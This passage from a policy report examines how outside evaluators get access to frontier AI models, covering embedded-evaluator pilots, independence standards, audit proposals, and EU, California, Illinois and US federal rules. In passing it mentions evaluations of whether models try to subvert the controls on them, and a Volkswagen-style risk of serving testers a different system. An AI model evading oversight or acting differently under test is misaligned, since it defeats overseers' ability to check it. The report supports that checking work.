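The main difficulty with this approach is that the strongest models are closed. Michaelov and colleagues answer that reported performance alone is not a good reason to choose a closed model for research, and that reviewers may reject a paper that uses one without justifying the choice. They make exceptions for work where the model's solutions can be checked and for studies of how products affect their users. Cost is now a weaker excuse for using a closed model, since public services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States let researchers examine the internal states of popular open-weight models for free.

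This is good advice for scientists, who can choose which models to study and limit their claims. But a government has to make decisions about the models that companies sell, and can't substitute an open model such as Pythia.

### What evaluators must be able to do and publish

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called for embedding outside evaluators in their companies. Later that month *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, asked how to make sure the results would be useful. The worry is that an evaluator could see everything inside a company and still leave the public no better informed, if the company chose the questions or could block the answers.

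AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has the fullest list of conditions. More than 100 people signed this open letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton; Arvind Narayanan, who criticised GPT-4's exam results; and Nathan Lambert, an early critic of OpenAI Evals.

The letter asks for access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. It says evaluators should control what they write and be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company could remove material only temporarily, and only to protect certain interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. The letter also says companies should embed several organisations and let them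 report where they disagree.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators themselves publish enough information for readers to interpret a result, judge its quality and limits, and use it in deployment decisions. It also recommends that other evaluators be able to replicate the work where feasible.

A company might object that publishing this much would reveal the secrets that confidential access is supposed to protect. The letter's rules on redaction only partly answer this objection, because a redaction can remove the evidence that readers most need, as happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic. The signatories say embedded evaluation complements public transparency and broader access for independent researchers but does not replace either.

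### Confidential access for approved evaluators

Some people would accept less publication in return for deeper access. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne set out the problem formally. Let P be what one side wants to keep private and R what the other side needs to know. There is a mutual privacy problem if

P(developer) ∩ R(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and P(evaluator) ∩ R(developer) ≠ ∅

meaning that each side needs something the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need the training data, which the developer wants to keep secret. The developer may want to watch the evaluator's work to make sure it stays within agreed limits, and so would see the evaluator's secret questions.

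One argument for giving evaluators privacy draws on the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some Volkswagen cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and kept the emission controls fully working only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place. It also controls the system, so it could serve evaluators a different version.

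There are two good objections to letting evaluators keep their methods secret. The first is that nobody else can catch their mistakes. Bucknall and his co-authors suggest that an accreditation body could check their work. The second is that developers may know best how to test their own models. After METR, under its earlier name, audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and his co-authors would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. The double-blind pilot at Google DeepMind tried a technical solution, but only for a small model and a fixed set of prompts.

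In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits with a much broader scope. Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI before leading AVERI, the auditing institute that took part in the double-blind pilot. He and his coauthors argue that public transparency can't be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Auditors would examine those details, along with a company's security and decision-making, and publish conclusions that others could rely on, as financial auditors do.

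The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. The proposal recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors get more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The upper two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, so for now even a thorough audit depends partly on the company's honesty. An audit would also lapse when its key assumptions stopped being true, for example because the model had changed.

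OpenAI's current pilot is an early test of this approach. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

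Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms under which Apollo and METR assess OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. METR can set its own priorities within its assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

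These concessions are real, but they still let assessors see less than an employee can. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

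### Who checks the evaluators

When evaluators get confidential access, the public has to trust them, and they have their own interests. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, AEF-1, is supposed to deal with this. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard leaves large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under review, but doesn't expressly bar such a competitor from controlling the evaluator. It also lets evaluators' donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

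Bak-Coleman also points to evaluators' interest in future access, which may be the hardest problem to fix. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back, and a disclosure form doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient. A legal right of access would reduce that incentive, because the company being tested could no longer refuse. Goodfire shows how close these relationships can become. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part of the pilot looks like contract work.

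Evaluators also face suspicion for their politics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic risk from AI. These ties are a reason to want evaluators with different backers, but they don't show that a finding is wrong.

Government evaluators may not be independent. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, is supposed to be, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

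Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and new ways of paying for audits. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee accounting firms after scandals at companies such as Enron. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would go further by having an independent body both accredit and fund evaluators. That would reduce the companies' influence over evaluators, but whoever ran the body would have considerable power over them.

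Open suites are useful even to people who favour audits. If an auditor reports that a released model rarely gives dangerous advice, anyone with access to the model can use an open suite to look for counterexamples. They cannot check the auditor's claims about training records or unreleased models this way.

### What the law requires

The rules that governments had adopted by December 2026, not all of them yet in force, combine disclosure and testing in different ways:

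| Rule | Disclosure or testing | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disclosure, plus testing for the most powerful models | Regulators, businesses that build on the model, and the public (a summary of training data) |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure of safety plans and risk assessments | The public, with incident reports to the state |
| US federal framework | Testing before release, voluntary | The government and unnamed partners |
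| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | Independent audits | Auditors, with a summary for the public |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to regulators on request. Developers must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for the summary has developers list the main datasets and the largest 10% of the web domains they collected from, by amount of content. A reader might learn from the summary that a developer had collected text from a site that hosts benchmarks, but not whether a particular exam question was in the training data.

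The Act also requires developers to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice.

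California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on publication. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator or reveal weights or training data. According to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California now wants mandatory audits. Illinois already has a law requiring them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from January 2028 developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish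 summaries.

The US government asks companies to share powerful new models with it before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use or how they reach their decisions. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out. Because both the test and the models are secret, the public cannot check either.

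In September, President Trump and six AI companies also signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If the companies choose and pay these auditors, Bak-Coleman's questions about job offers and future access will apply to the auditors too.
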